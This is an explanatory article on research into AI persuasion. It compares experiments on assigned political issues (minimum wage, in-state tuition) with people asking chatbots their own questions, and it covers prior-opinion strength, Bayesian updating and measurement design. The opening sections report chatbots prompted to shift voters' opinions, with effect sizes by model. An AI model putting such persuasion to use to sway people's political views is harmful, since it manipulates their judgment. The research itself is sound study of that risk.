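# AI persuasion on questions people choose and on issues researchers assign

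## Who picks the question and how strong the opinion is

AI persuasion is a change in people's opinions caused by what an artificial intelligence system writes, either in a single text or in a conversation. Most research on it concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to reply to whatever a person types, and the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build on them. Much of the worry behind this research is political. A campaign or a foreign government could use a chatbot to argue with a great many voters at once, and researchers want to know how much those voters' opinions would change.

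For that purpose, it makes sense to give a few thousand people a well-known political issue and tell the chatbot which side to argue. At home, people usually ask a chatbot their own questions, and may well do so because they know little about the matter and have no settled view. Whether an AI has more influence over them than over survey participants with a ready opinion on a famous issue is an empirical question. Testing it requires first identifying how the experiment differs from the private chat, because there is more than one difference.

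### The standard experiment

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests whether a short warning makes people harder to influence. It follows the usual order. Participants gave their attitude on a political topic, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then answered the attitude questions again.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first answered questions about their politics, including their positions on several policies. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of two issues: whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or whether illegal immigrants should be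 eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. They also randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot or to join a control group that had no conversation. Most of the control group watched a 30-second video unrelated to politics. The chatbot group exchanged typed messages with an AI for up to 500 seconds. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted seven turns, in which the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot 614. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale.

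The persuasion effect is the average difference in that final answer between the people who talked to the persuading AI and the control group. Answers to the same survey question vary a little over time even when nothing has happened in between, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that change to the chatbot. Because people were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or not, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. The earlier answers mainly make the estimate more precise.

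Chen and colleagues report most of their effects as a change in the share of participants who hold a given position. On tuition, they counted any degree of support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0, so an effect of 0.20 means that 20 more people in every hundred supported the policy than in the control group. In the first experiment (August 2025, 12,988 people, four models), the chatbots argued for in-state tuition and against the minimum wage rise. They shifted the share on tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate shifted it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted the share by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The advertisement figure is weaker evidence because the advertisement failed to load, and the researchers had to reweight the result of an earlier experiment to fit the new sample.

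The second experiment (November 2025, 6,157 people) used newer models, except for Grok 4, which was in both experiments. Each chatbot now argued against the side the participant had taken beforehand.

| Model | Overall effect | Arguing for the policy, to opponents | Arguing against the policy, to supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
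| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

*Effects in percentage points against the control group, from Chen and colleagues, averaged over the two issues.*

On tuition, the direction of the argument made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 31.4 points on people who had opposed the policy and 7.1 points on people who had supported it. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this difference, because supporters and opponents may differ in how open they are to persuasion. The opponents may have been less certain of their views, but the background measures the researchers list cover only positions, party, ideology and demographics, not certainty.

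The second experiment allowed no neutral answer beforehand, so everyone had to pick a side. One participant told a pro-tuition chatbot, "I'm on the fence", but had been recorded as an opponent, since only people who had marked disagreement got a chatbot that argued for the policy. People also counted as persuaded only if they crossed a threshold. A person just short of it counts as fully persuaded after a small move, while a fierce opponent who becomes a mild one counts as unmoved. The share persuaded therefore depends heavily on people near the middle, some of whom probably had little opinion to begin with.

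The best way to judge how persuasive current AI systems are is to compare them with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved agreement with British policy proposals by 8.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

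These effects are measured in points of agreement, so they can't be compared directly with the shares in the table. The same experiments give fairly good evidence of where the AI's advantage comes from. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead disappeared over debaters who had since had extra coaching.

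### Choice of question and strength of opinion

In all these experiments, the people whose opinions were measured had no say in the subject. An assigned question is one the researcher gives the participant, and a self-chosen question is one a person brings because they want an answer.

Assigned questions are a less neutral baseline than they may appear. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters voted for the policy proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI then argued the same ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tests what happens when people learn that a chatbot means to persuade them, used 60 policy stances from a pool of 688 and favoured those that had produced the largest shifts in earlier research. This was sensible, because a study cannot measure a reduction in persuasion if there is no persuasion to reduce. But issues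 picked for their persuadability will tend to show larger effects than issues drawn at random, which raises the baseline for any comparison with self-chosen questions.

Choice also changes how the message reaches the person. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Experiments pay people to sit through the conversation, so they measure only whether people accept the message. Campaigns also have to spend money getting voters to receive it. Including the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. They judged that the difficulty of getting voters to engage at scale kept the threat small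 for the time being. That difficulty largely goes away when people choose the question, because they have opened the conversation themselves and want to read the reply. They won't necessarily believe it, and they may read more critically when they care enough about a question to ask it.

Strength of opinion is separate from who picks the question. A person's prior opinion is what they think about a question just before the conversation with the AI. A weak prior is one that is absent, uncertain or based on little knowledge, wherever it falls on the scale. Somebody who marks 50 out of 100 may have settled in the middle after years of thought, while somebody who marks 80 may have had no view until they took the survey. An issue is entrenched when most people hold firm opinions on it, usually because it touches their party, identity or values. Immigration and the minimum wage are examples, though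 an individual can still have a weak prior on an entrenched issue.

Who picks the question is easy to confuse with how strong the opinion is, because the two often vary together. A researcher who wants a politically important issue will tend to choose one on which opinions are entrenched, while people often look something up because they lack a view. If an everyday conversation about an unfamiliar local tax moved somebody further than a survey conversation about the minimum wage, the reason could be that they chose the question, that they had no opinion to defend, or both.

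Who picks the question and how strong the person's opinion is can vary independently, which gives four combinations. Fisher and colleagues, in a study of biased chatbots that GeekWire reported on, assigned people obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage with stricter terms for divorce. The opposite case is people who bring a subject they are already sure about, and the dialogues in which an AI argues with believers about their conspiracy theories come close to that.

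| | Firm prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned question** | A lifelong supporter of a higher minimum wage draws that issue in the experiment by Chen and colleagues | A participant who has never heard of covenant marriage has to discuss it with a chatbot |
| **Self-chosen question** | A person convinced of a conspiracy theory asks a chatbot about the evidence for it | **The case to be tested:** a tenant with no view on rent control asks a chatbot whether it works, because the city votes on it next month |

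### Persuading and answering

The AI's instructions also differ, and the effect of different instructions can look like an effect of choice or of weak opinion. In the benchmark, the simpler of two prompts told the chatbot to "persuade the user to oppose" the minimum wage rise, and to make people who already opposed it oppose it more strongly. In the election studies by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots were told to support one of the top two candidates, The Spokesman-Review reported. The tenant who asks about rent control, by contrast, is using a system whose task is to answer.

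An answer can still move opinion. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) examines texts about historical events. According to Yale University's press release on the study, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the summaries popular chatbots give in reply to simple factual queries can influence people's social and political views even though nobody meant them to. The influence in such cases comes from slant, a consistent lean in an AI's answers toward one side, whether or not anyone told it to persuade.

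An AI that simply answers a question may be less or more persuasive than one told to persuade, and the size of the difference is hard to guess because prompt wording alone can have a large effect. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points with the plain prompt and 11.0 with a prompt that told it to rely on facts and evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the factual prompt. If rewording the instruction to persuade can nearly halve one model's effect, removing it could easily do as much, since an even-handed answer pushes the reader less in any one direction.

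There is also a reason to expect the opposite. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* finds that people change their views less when they know the chatbot intends to persuade them. Participants in experiments sometimes know this. In a sample conversation from the benchmark, the chatbot introduced itself as "an AI designed to discuss and persuade". Somebody who asks a factual question gets no such notice and may be less on guard.

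*User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) changes the AI's task but still assigns the question. The study had 937 Americans seek information from ChatGPT for an imagined social situation, over at least five turns, and report their attitudes before and after. The topics came from health, science and policy, and only some were controversial, so in outline the study is closer to everyday use than the benchmark is. But the researchers drew each person's topic at random, and participants, unlike the tenant, asked about it because their payment depended on doing so.

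### The claim under test

With these distinctions in hand one can put the claim precisely: the same AI, under the same instructions, has a larger persuasion effect on self-chosen questions where people have a weak prior than on assigned questions where people have a firm one. Write E for the persuasion effect in each of the four combinations. The claim is then

E(self-chosen, weak) > E(assigned, firm),

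and the gap splits into two parts:

E(self-chosen, weak) − E(assigned, firm) = [E(self-chosen, weak) − E(assigned, weak)] + [E(assigned, weak) − E(assigned, firm)].

The first bracket is what choosing the question adds when the prior is weak either way. The second is what a weak prior adds when the researcher does the choosing. The distinction has practical weight. If the whole gap sits in the second bracket, then experiments on obscure assigned issues already give a usable estimate of everyday influence, and nobody needs the more difficult test in which people bring their own questions. Only a positive first bracket would mean that assigned questions, however obscure, understate what happens in ordinary use. (One can also split the gap the other way round, through self-chosen questions with firm priors. The parts will come out differently if choice matters more for people with weak opinions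 than for people with firm ones.)

Whatever the split, E must measure how far the AI moves opinions in a particular direction. A person with no view on rent control will probably form one after reading any decent article or book about it, so opinion formation alone isn't evidence of the AI's influence. That influence is the part of the change that depends on which way the AI leans. The control group for a self-chosen question should therefore be people who also wanted an answer but got one from a source without that lean.

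A gap of zero or below would count against the claim, provided the estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference that anyone would care about. When Chen and colleagues pooled the two directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tuition, they got an average effect of 19.3 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.5 to 43.1. Each direction gave a fairly tight estimate, but the two were so far apart that their average was of little use for predicting a third case. A test with only a handful of questions could produce a similarly wide interval, and a null result would then leave the claim unresolved.

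The weaker thesis that choice itself matters would fail if people who brought a question changed their views no more than people with equally weak prior opinions who were assigned the same question. The claim could also hold for an AI instructed to persuade but fail for one that only answers. The finding would then apply to campaigns and other deliberate persuaders, and would have little bearing on the tenant.

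## Measuring how strong an opinion is before the conversation

Testing that claim means sorting people by the strength of their prior opinion, which their position on an opinion scale doesn't reveal.

### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years in the late 1950s. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everybody had answered at random.

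Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If people had been changing their minds, the second interview's answers should have been the better predictor, because there was less time for change before the third. He concluded that the public on any one issue consists mainly of a group with fixed opinions and a group whose answers are random. One question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power, fitted this "black and white" model almost perfectly. On the others, he had to allow for a small number of people who changed their minds. Political scientists now call the random answers nonattitudes.

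Nonattitudes are hard to detect, even with repeated interviews. Suppose a share p of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses by flipping a coin. The share on the same side in two interviews is then p + (1 − p)/2, so a share of 13 in 20 implies that p is 0.3. More than half of the people who answered consistently would be guessers. Even among those who gave three consistent answers, guessers would make up more than a third. A consistent answer is therefore only modest evidence of a firm prior, although a change of side within a week or two is a fairly good sign of a weak one.

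Unstable answers could also come from badly written questions. To check this, Converse searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had raised a controversy without prompting. Their answers to the standard questions on that controversy were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the questions worked for people who had something to say. But answers could also be unstable because some people see good reasons on both sides and think of different ones on different days.

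In the same check, people who brought up a subject themselves tended to have firmer opinions, so a researcher can't assume that someone who chooses a question has a weak prior. Somebody who asks a chatbot about rent control may be looking for a first view or for arguments to support one they already hold.

### What makes an opinion strong

Psychologists usually speak of attitudes, meaning how favourably a person judges something, and of attitude strength. In 1995, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined a strong attitude by its consequences: it lasts, resists change, and influences how people think and act. Researchers can't use this definition to sort participants in a persuasion experiment, because if a weak attitude is one that moves, weak attitudes move further by definition. They need to measure other features of the attitude before the conversation, then test whether those features predict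 the shift.

*Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality* (Roberts, 2017), a proposal for questions in a Swiss social survey, lists eight such features from a review by Howe and Krosnick. They are knowledge, certainty, how much a person has thought about the subject, extremity, how easily the attitude comes to mind, ambivalence, emotional intensity and importance. The table gives questions for the features that matter most here and a check on stability.

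| Feature | Sample question | Answer that suggests a weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How certain are you of your opinion on rent control? | Not at all certain |
| Knowledge | What effects can rent control have? List as many as you can. | One or none |
| Earlier thought | Before today, how much had you thought about rent control? | Not at all |
| Ambivalence | Do you see good reasons on one side, on both sides, or can't you say? | Can't say |
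| Stability | The opinion question itself, a week or two apart | A different side each time |
| Importance | How important is rent control to you personally? | None, because an important question can come with a weak prior |

*The importance question follows the wording in Roberts. The others are illustrations.*

Researchers need to score importance separately from other measures of opinion strength. A tenant who has to vote on rent control next month may call the issue extremely important and know nothing about it. Averaging all the answers into one score would put this tenant in the middle, alongside people who are moderately sure about something they don't much care about.

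It's safer to report how the shift varies with each feature of opinion strength than to average the features into a single score. The features tend to go together, as Roberts notes, but not closely enough to be interchangeable. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* measured ego involvement, certainty, importance, knowledge and extremity, and found that they formed two clusters associated with different ways of resisting a message. Single features aren't fully reliable either. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note that earlier research is mixed on whether certainty or ambivalence predicts how well an attitude lasts.

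Most of these features can be measured either by asking people about themselves or by a more objective test. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that both kinds of measure are useful. People may feel well informed about an issue but be unable to list any facts about it, and how informed they feel can predict different things from how much they can list.

However, taking an objective test can change how certain people feel about their opinion. In one experiment the review describes, students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took either a very easy or a very hard quiz. The researchers told them their score reflected how much they had thought about the arguments. Students who got the easy quiz believed they had thought more and felt more certain of their opinion. A hard quiz about rent control just before a chatbot conversation could therefore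 weaken the opinion it was meant to measure. Withholding the scores should help, and the control group has to take the same quiz.

### Why a weak prior should move further

The main theoretical reason to expect larger shifts from weak priors is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, apply it to voters. In their model a voter has a best guess about something, such as how honest a politician is, and some uncertainty around that guess. New information also comes with some uncertainty. The revised guess is

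new opinion = prior + (message − prior) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²).

Here σ₀² is the variance of the prior, which is large when the person thinks many different values are plausible. The variance of the message, σ₁², is large when the person takes the message to be a poor guide to the truth. Precision is one divided by the variance. Written with precisions, the new opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = (prior precision × prior + message precision × message) / (prior precision + message precision).

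Two people who both answer 40 beforehand and read the same message pointing to 80 can shift by different amounts. If one person's prior has nine times the precision of the message, their new opinion is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, a shift of 4 points. If the other person's prior has the same precision as the message, their new opinion is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60, a shift of 20 points, which is five times as large.

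The shift also depends on the distance between prior and message. A person with an equally weak prior who starts at 70 moves only 5 points toward the message at 80. Someone who looked only at shifts would wrongly conclude that this person's prior is firm.

One way around this is to randomly assign people to one of two AIs that lean in opposite directions. If one points to 80 and the other to 20, people with the firm prior end up at 44 or 38, a gap of 6 points, and people with the weak prior end up at 60 or 30, a gap of 30. The gap doesn't depend on their starting point. This is especially useful for people with no opinion at all. Their prior has zero precision, so in the model they adopt the message's position whatever number they marked beforehand, and the distance they move from that number doesn't measure how persuadable they were.

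The model also implies that a large shift in a weak opinion is easy to undo, because the opinion is still fairly weak after the conversation. Precisions add up, so the firm opinion now has ten times the precision of a single message, while the weak one has only twice. If both people then read an equally credible article pointing to 20, the first moves from 44 to about 42 and the second from 60 to about 47.

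Gerber and Green developed the formula for factual beliefs, and point out that political opinions usually mix beliefs with preferences. A tenant may learn that rent control discourages building and still support it, because staying in their flat matters more to them. This tenant has a weak prior about the facts but a firm preference, so their overall opinion may hardly move even if the AI changes their beliefs about housing.

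### Distrust and motivated reasoning

The formula assumes the source is unbiased. Bullock (2007) explains in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* that people who suspect a bias have to correct for it before they average. If the person with the weak prior thinks the chatbot exaggerates by 20 points, they treat 80 as 60 and move 10 points instead of 20.

Motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a conclusion one would like to be true, can have the same result. Gerber and Green represent it as a number below 1 that scales down unwelcome information. A person who discounts half the distance to an unwelcome message also reads 80 as 60 and moves 10 points. A trusting, impartial reader whose prior is three times as precise as the message moves 10 points too. All three readers produce the same data, so a researcher who infers the strength of an opinion from the size of the shift may be measuring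 distrust or motivated reasoning instead.

Evidence on whether distrust of AI weakens persuasion is mixed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot was meant to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues with people who believe in conspiracy theories, found no clear effect of such a warning. Belief fell by 9.1 points among those who got the warning, an estimated 1.8 points less than in the standard dialogue. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the two findings are compatible. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues depended heavily on the AI's use of facts and reasoned argument, and people may be able to weigh a fact without trusting the motives of whoever presents it.

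People can only discount an unreliable source if they know it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants that had been helpful with assistants that had not. When participants got no feedback on the answers, the assistant's record made no difference to how persuasive it was. People who ask about an unfamiliar subject often get no such feedback either, so they may give a poor chatbot as much weight as a good one, and a weak prior gives them little reason to doubt what it says.

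The classic evidence for motivated reasoning is a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters crime. Both groups were more critical of the study that contradicted their view, and reading contrary evidence hardened their views. Gerber and Green argue that most findings of this kind don't establish bias, because a person with good reasons for a belief should be sceptical of a study that contradicts it. A proper test compares people who are equally uncertain beforehand and trust the source equally.

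Kunda (1987) comes closer to that standard. She selected coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly the same prior opinion about the dangers of coffee. The women who drank coffee were less convinced by evidence that it harms women. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, used repeated interviews with the same voters and found that party loyalty biased their perceptions of political figures and events, even within a Bayesian model.

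Some bias of this sort probably exists, and it is likely to be larger on partisan issues. This complicates any comparison between an entrenched issue and an obscure one. People may move less on immigration because they are more certain, because they don't want to agree with the other party, or both. Comparing people in the same party who differ in how certain they are about the same issue removes at least part of the problem.

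There is also evidence that firm opinions are sometimes easier to move than weak ones. *Attitude Strength* describes an experiment in which people read a message against their own view on gun control. People whose view had a strong moral basis were less open than others to a one-sided message, but more open when the message also acknowledged a good argument for the reader's side. Chatbots often present both sides when they answer a question, so the extra persuasion seen among people with weak opinions could be smaller in everyday use than in experiments where the AI argues for only one side.

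The most direct evidence from AI research only partly fits the Bayesian prediction. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants reported less influence from the AI when their initial belief was stronger, as the formula predicts. They also reported less influence when they thought the AI disagreed with them, whereas the formula predicts a larger shift when the two positions are further apart. Social judgment theory does predict that people will reject messages too far from their own position. However, both results rely on participants' own estimates of the AI's influence, which may be inaccurate.

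### How measurement errors show up in the results

People at the midpoint of the scale may be torn between two good arguments, or may have settled on a compromise. A researcher who treats them all as ignorant puts people with well-developed opinions in the group with weak opinions. The researcher can detect this error by splitting the people at the midpoint by knowledge or certainty and checking whether the two groups react differently to the AI. Better answer options also help to tell these people apart. One question that Roberts takes from a Pew survey offers two opposing statements, plus "Both equally" and "Neither", and several others offer "Can't choose" as well as a neutral answer.

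Another shortcut is to rate topics instead of people, as Salvi and colleagues did when they sorted debate topics by the strength of opinion on them. But different people care about different things. Converse found that none of his eight issues had a clear majority with real opinions on it, and that a person with firm views on race policy might have none on foreign aid. Suppose people with a firm prior shift 4 points and people with a weak one shift 20. If 70 percent of participants have a firm prior on one topic and 30 percent on another, the average shifts are 8.8 and 15.2 points. Comparing the topics gives a difference of 6.4 points, which understates the 16-point difference between people with firm and weak priors. The signs of this error are that certainty varies widely within each topic and that the shift varies more with a person's own certainty than with the topic's average.

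Asking people for an opinion can also lead them to form one. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, reports Maio and Olson's finding that stating an attitude can make it come to mind more easily, and that the attitude may then affect later judgments. A tenant with no view on rent control who has to choose a number on a scale before the conversation may think of a reason for that number and then feel some need to stick to it. The experiment would then measure a change of opinion, whereas in ordinary use the tenant would be forming one. The question could instead make the tenant easier to persuade, if it draws attention to what the AI is about to argue.

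The standard check is the Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon. The researcher randomly decides both who talks to the AI and who answers the opinion question beforehand. Everyone answers it at the end. With invented averages, the result might look like this:

| | Talks to the AI | No persuasive conversation | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an opinion beforehand | 62 | 50 | 12 |
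| Gives no opinion beforehand | 68 | 50 | 18 |

In this example, asking beforehand reduced the persuasion effect by 6 points. If the two control groups also differed, asking would have changed opinions even without the AI. Estimating the difference between two effects as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many people. Researchers also can't separate firm from weak opinions among people who answered nothing beforehand, because they don't know how strong those opinions were. A partial solution is to ask everyone how much they know and have already thought about the issue, and to randomise only whether they are asked their position.

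Noise in the answers produces an error that looks exactly like the effect under study. People who give an unusually low answer on one occasion tend to give a higher one on the next, because part of the low answer was chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the group's average and spread stay the same, then

expected second answer = group average + r × (first answer − group average),

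where r is the correlation between the two answers. Take a group with an average of 50 and a person who first marks 20. With firm opinions and an r of 0.9, the expected second answer is 23. With weak opinions and an r of 0.5 it is 35. Without any conversation, the weak group has moved 15 points and the firm group 3, the same ratio of five to one as in the Bayesian example.

Regression to the mean is most easily mistaken for persuasion when the AI argues against whatever side a person took, because both then move the person's answer in the same direction. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues used this design, but it had a control group to guard against the mistake. A comparison of firm and weak prior opinions needs a control group for each, chosen by the same rule as the people who talk to the AI. If the controls with weak prior opinions also move toward the middle, regression is affecting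 the results.

Asking several questions reduces the noise in the measurement itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with a series of statements before and after the conversation. If four statements each have an r of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has an r of about 0.8, and the false shift in the example falls from 15 points to 6.

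Confidence ratings regress too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the answers chosen for the final conversations had an average confidence of 95 percent beforehand and 81 percent afterwards. Some of that drop might have happened without a conversation, because confidence that starts at 95 percent can fall much further than it can rise. The conversations may also have raised doubts. Bullock points out that the usual Bayesian model can't account for such a fall, since in that model any new information makes people more certain, although other Bayesian models can.

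The ends of the scale also limit how far opinions can move. A person at 90 can move up only 10 points, while a person at 50 can move up 50. Firm opinions are often extreme, so when the AI argues for the side people already favour, those with firm priors may appear immovable only because they have little room left on the scale. When it argues against that side, they have the most room to move. Signs of this problem include many answers at exactly 0 or 100 and a difference in movement between people with firm and weak priors that depends on which way the AI argues.

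It's better to compare people who start at the same point on the scale but differ in certainty, and to have the AI argue in both directions. Dividing each shift by the room left on the scale is less useful because it counts a person who goes from 95 to 100 as fully persuaded.

### A measurement procedure

The following steps take a few minutes per person and work for both assigned and self-chosen questions.

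1. Let the person read the assigned question or write down their own. Then ask whether they have an opinion on it, with "not yet" as an ordinary answer.
2. Ask how much they had thought about it before today, and have them list what they know about it in their own words. Don't give them a score.
3. Ask a random half for their position, on three or four statements with a 0–100 scale and a separate "can't say". Ask that half how certain they are, and whether they see good reasons on one side or both.
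4. Ask everyone how important the question is to them, and keep the answer out of any score for strength.
5. Have some of the control group answer the position questions again a week or two later, before they read anything more about the subject, and calculate r separately for people with firm and weak priors.
6. Decide what counts as a weak prior before looking at any final opinions. For example, it could be "not yet" in the first step, or low certainty together with no more than one item on the list. Also report how the persuasion effect changes across the full range of certainty and knowledge, so that the result doesn't depend on where the line falls.

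## What theories of involvement predict for questions people choose

Involvement is psychologists' term for how much a question matters to someone. Since the 1950s, they have disagreed about whether involvement makes people harder to persuade. People usually care about the questions they choose, so the disagreement extends to how easily an AI will persuade them on those questions.

### Why experiments and surveys disagreed

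Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, tried to explain why experiments found much more persuasion than surveys did. In many of the experiments he reviewed, a third to a half of the audience changed their opinion after hearing or reading a message. Surveys during real campaigns found very little change. The best known followed voters through the 1940 US presidential election, and its researchers estimated that the campaign had changed the political position of only about 5 percent.

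Hovland concluded that both results could be right, because experimenters and survey researchers studied different situations. Experimenters exposed all their participants to the message, while people at home choose what to listen to and mostly choose speakers they already agree with. Experimenters also tended to measure opinions straight after the message, often in a classroom, where the source had some authority. Because they wanted a measurable effect, they looked for issues on which opinions could move, whereas survey researchers asked about matters like voting, where people had long-standing commitments.

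AI experiments have the captive audience and quick measurement of the laboratory, but many use the kind of issue that Hovland associated with surveys, such as immigration or the minimum wage.

| | Classic experiment | Campaign survey | Typical AI experiment | Self-chosen question, weak prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | Captive | Mostly people who already agree | Captive and paid | People who want an answer |
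| **Issue** | One on which opinions move easily | One with deep commitments | Often entrenched | New to the person |
| **Source** | Often has some authority | Often a known partisan | A chatbot with orders to argue one side | A chatbot that has a question to answer |
| **Time of measurement** | Immediately | Often much later | Usually immediately | Up to the researcher |

By Hovland's reasoning, the last column should produce large shifts. Its audience is self-selected, which in his account is a reason to expect small ones, but the selection works differently. Hovland's listeners chose a speaker whose side they knew. The tenant who asks whether rent control works has chosen a subject and doesn't yet know what the answer will be. (Somebody who asks why rent control always fails has come closer to choosing a side.)

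The campaign surveys may also have understated the effect of campaigns. In a later review, Iyengar and Simon find that campaigns have more effect than is commonly believed, and they attribute the stronger evidence to new methods, including experiments. They note that researchers now also measure what voters learn and which issues they think about, as well as how they vote. A chatbot could influence what the tenant learns and which issues they think about before it changes their vote.

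### Social judgment theory

Hovland and the psychologist Muzafer Sherif developed a further explanation for the small effects on issues with deep commitments. According to Shepard's *Carl Iver Hovland*, Sherif completed their book *Social Judgment* after Hovland died in 1961.

Social judgment theory describes an opinion as a set of ranges around a point. The latitude of acceptance contains the positions a person finds acceptable, the latitude of rejection contains those they find objectionable, and the positions they neither accept nor reject lie between the two. Researchers can measure these ranges by showing people statements that run from one extreme to the other and asking which they could accept and which they object to.

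People compare a message with their own position. If the message falls within or near the latitude of acceptance, it seems closer to their view than it is, and they move toward it. If it falls well inside the latitude of rejection, it seems further away than it is, and they move little or not at all. A more distant message therefore produces a larger shift only up to a point.

Suppose a landlord puts support for rent control at 20 out of 100 and objects to any position above 40. A tenant with no view marks 50 and objects only to positions below 10 or above 90. If an AI argues for 80, that position is well inside the landlord's latitude of rejection (the range of positions the landlord objects to), so the landlord's view doesn't change, while the tenant's may shift a lot. The AI might have more success with the landlord by arguing for 35. But the Bayesian formula predicts that a landlord who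 trusts the AI will shift more in response to 80 than to 35.

In this theory, high involvement means a wide latitude of rejection. The Sherifs called it ego involvement and had in mind issues that touch a person's identity, such as the prohibition of alcohol for a member of a temperance group. Researchers often studied it by comparing committed people with less committed ones. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann object in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* that such groups also differ in how extreme their views are and how much they already know, so involvement may not be what makes the committed people resist. Even researchers who used the theory had difficulty defining involvement, and *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a set of studies from 1973, treats how to specify its different degrees as an unsolved problem.

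The tenant cares about the question because of the rent, and that is no particular reason to expect a wide latitude of rejection. Social judgment theory therefore predicts a large shift in the tenant's view. It would predict a smaller shift if the tenant belonged to a party with a firm line on housing.

### Two ways of reading a message

Two theories from around 1980 instead assume that involvement changes how people read a message, so whether it makes them more or less persuadable depends on the message's content.

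In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking through the arguments. People who elaborate a lot take the central route, and their opinion depends on how good they find the arguments. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or whether they like the speaker. The central route requires both the motivation and the ability to think through the arguments. Involvement provides motivation, while ability depends on things like prior knowledge and freedom from distraction.

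Petty and colleagues tested the model in 1983 with a disposable razor they had invented. They had 160 students read a booklet of 12 magazine advertisements, one of which was for the new "Edge" razor. Half of the students learned that they could pick a disposable razor as a gift afterwards and that Edge would soon be on trial sale in their city. The others would pick a toothpaste, and read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast. The advertisement contained either five strong arguments, such as a test in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, or five weak ones, such as "Designed with the bathroom in mind". It also showed either two sports stars or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California. With 20 students in each of the eight groups, the average ratings on a scale from −4 to +4 were:

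| Arguments | People in the advertisement | Low involvement (toothpaste as gift) | High involvement (razor as gift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Sports stars | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Strong | Ordinary people | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| Weak | Sports stars | 1.21 | −1.36 |
| Weak | Ordinary people | −0.12 | −1.10 |

Replacing the weak arguments with strong ones raised the rating by about 0.9 points among students who expected toothpaste and by 3.1 points among those who expected a razor. The sports stars raised it by about 1.1 points in the toothpaste group and made no clear difference in the razor group.

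Overall, students who expected a razor were more sceptical of Edge, as social judgment theory predicts. Their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other students. But this difference combines two opposite effects. Involvement lowered the rating by about 1.8 points when the arguments were weak and raised it by about 0.5 when they were strong. An experiment that used only one set of arguments would have found that involvement makes people either harder or easier to persuade, depending on the set.

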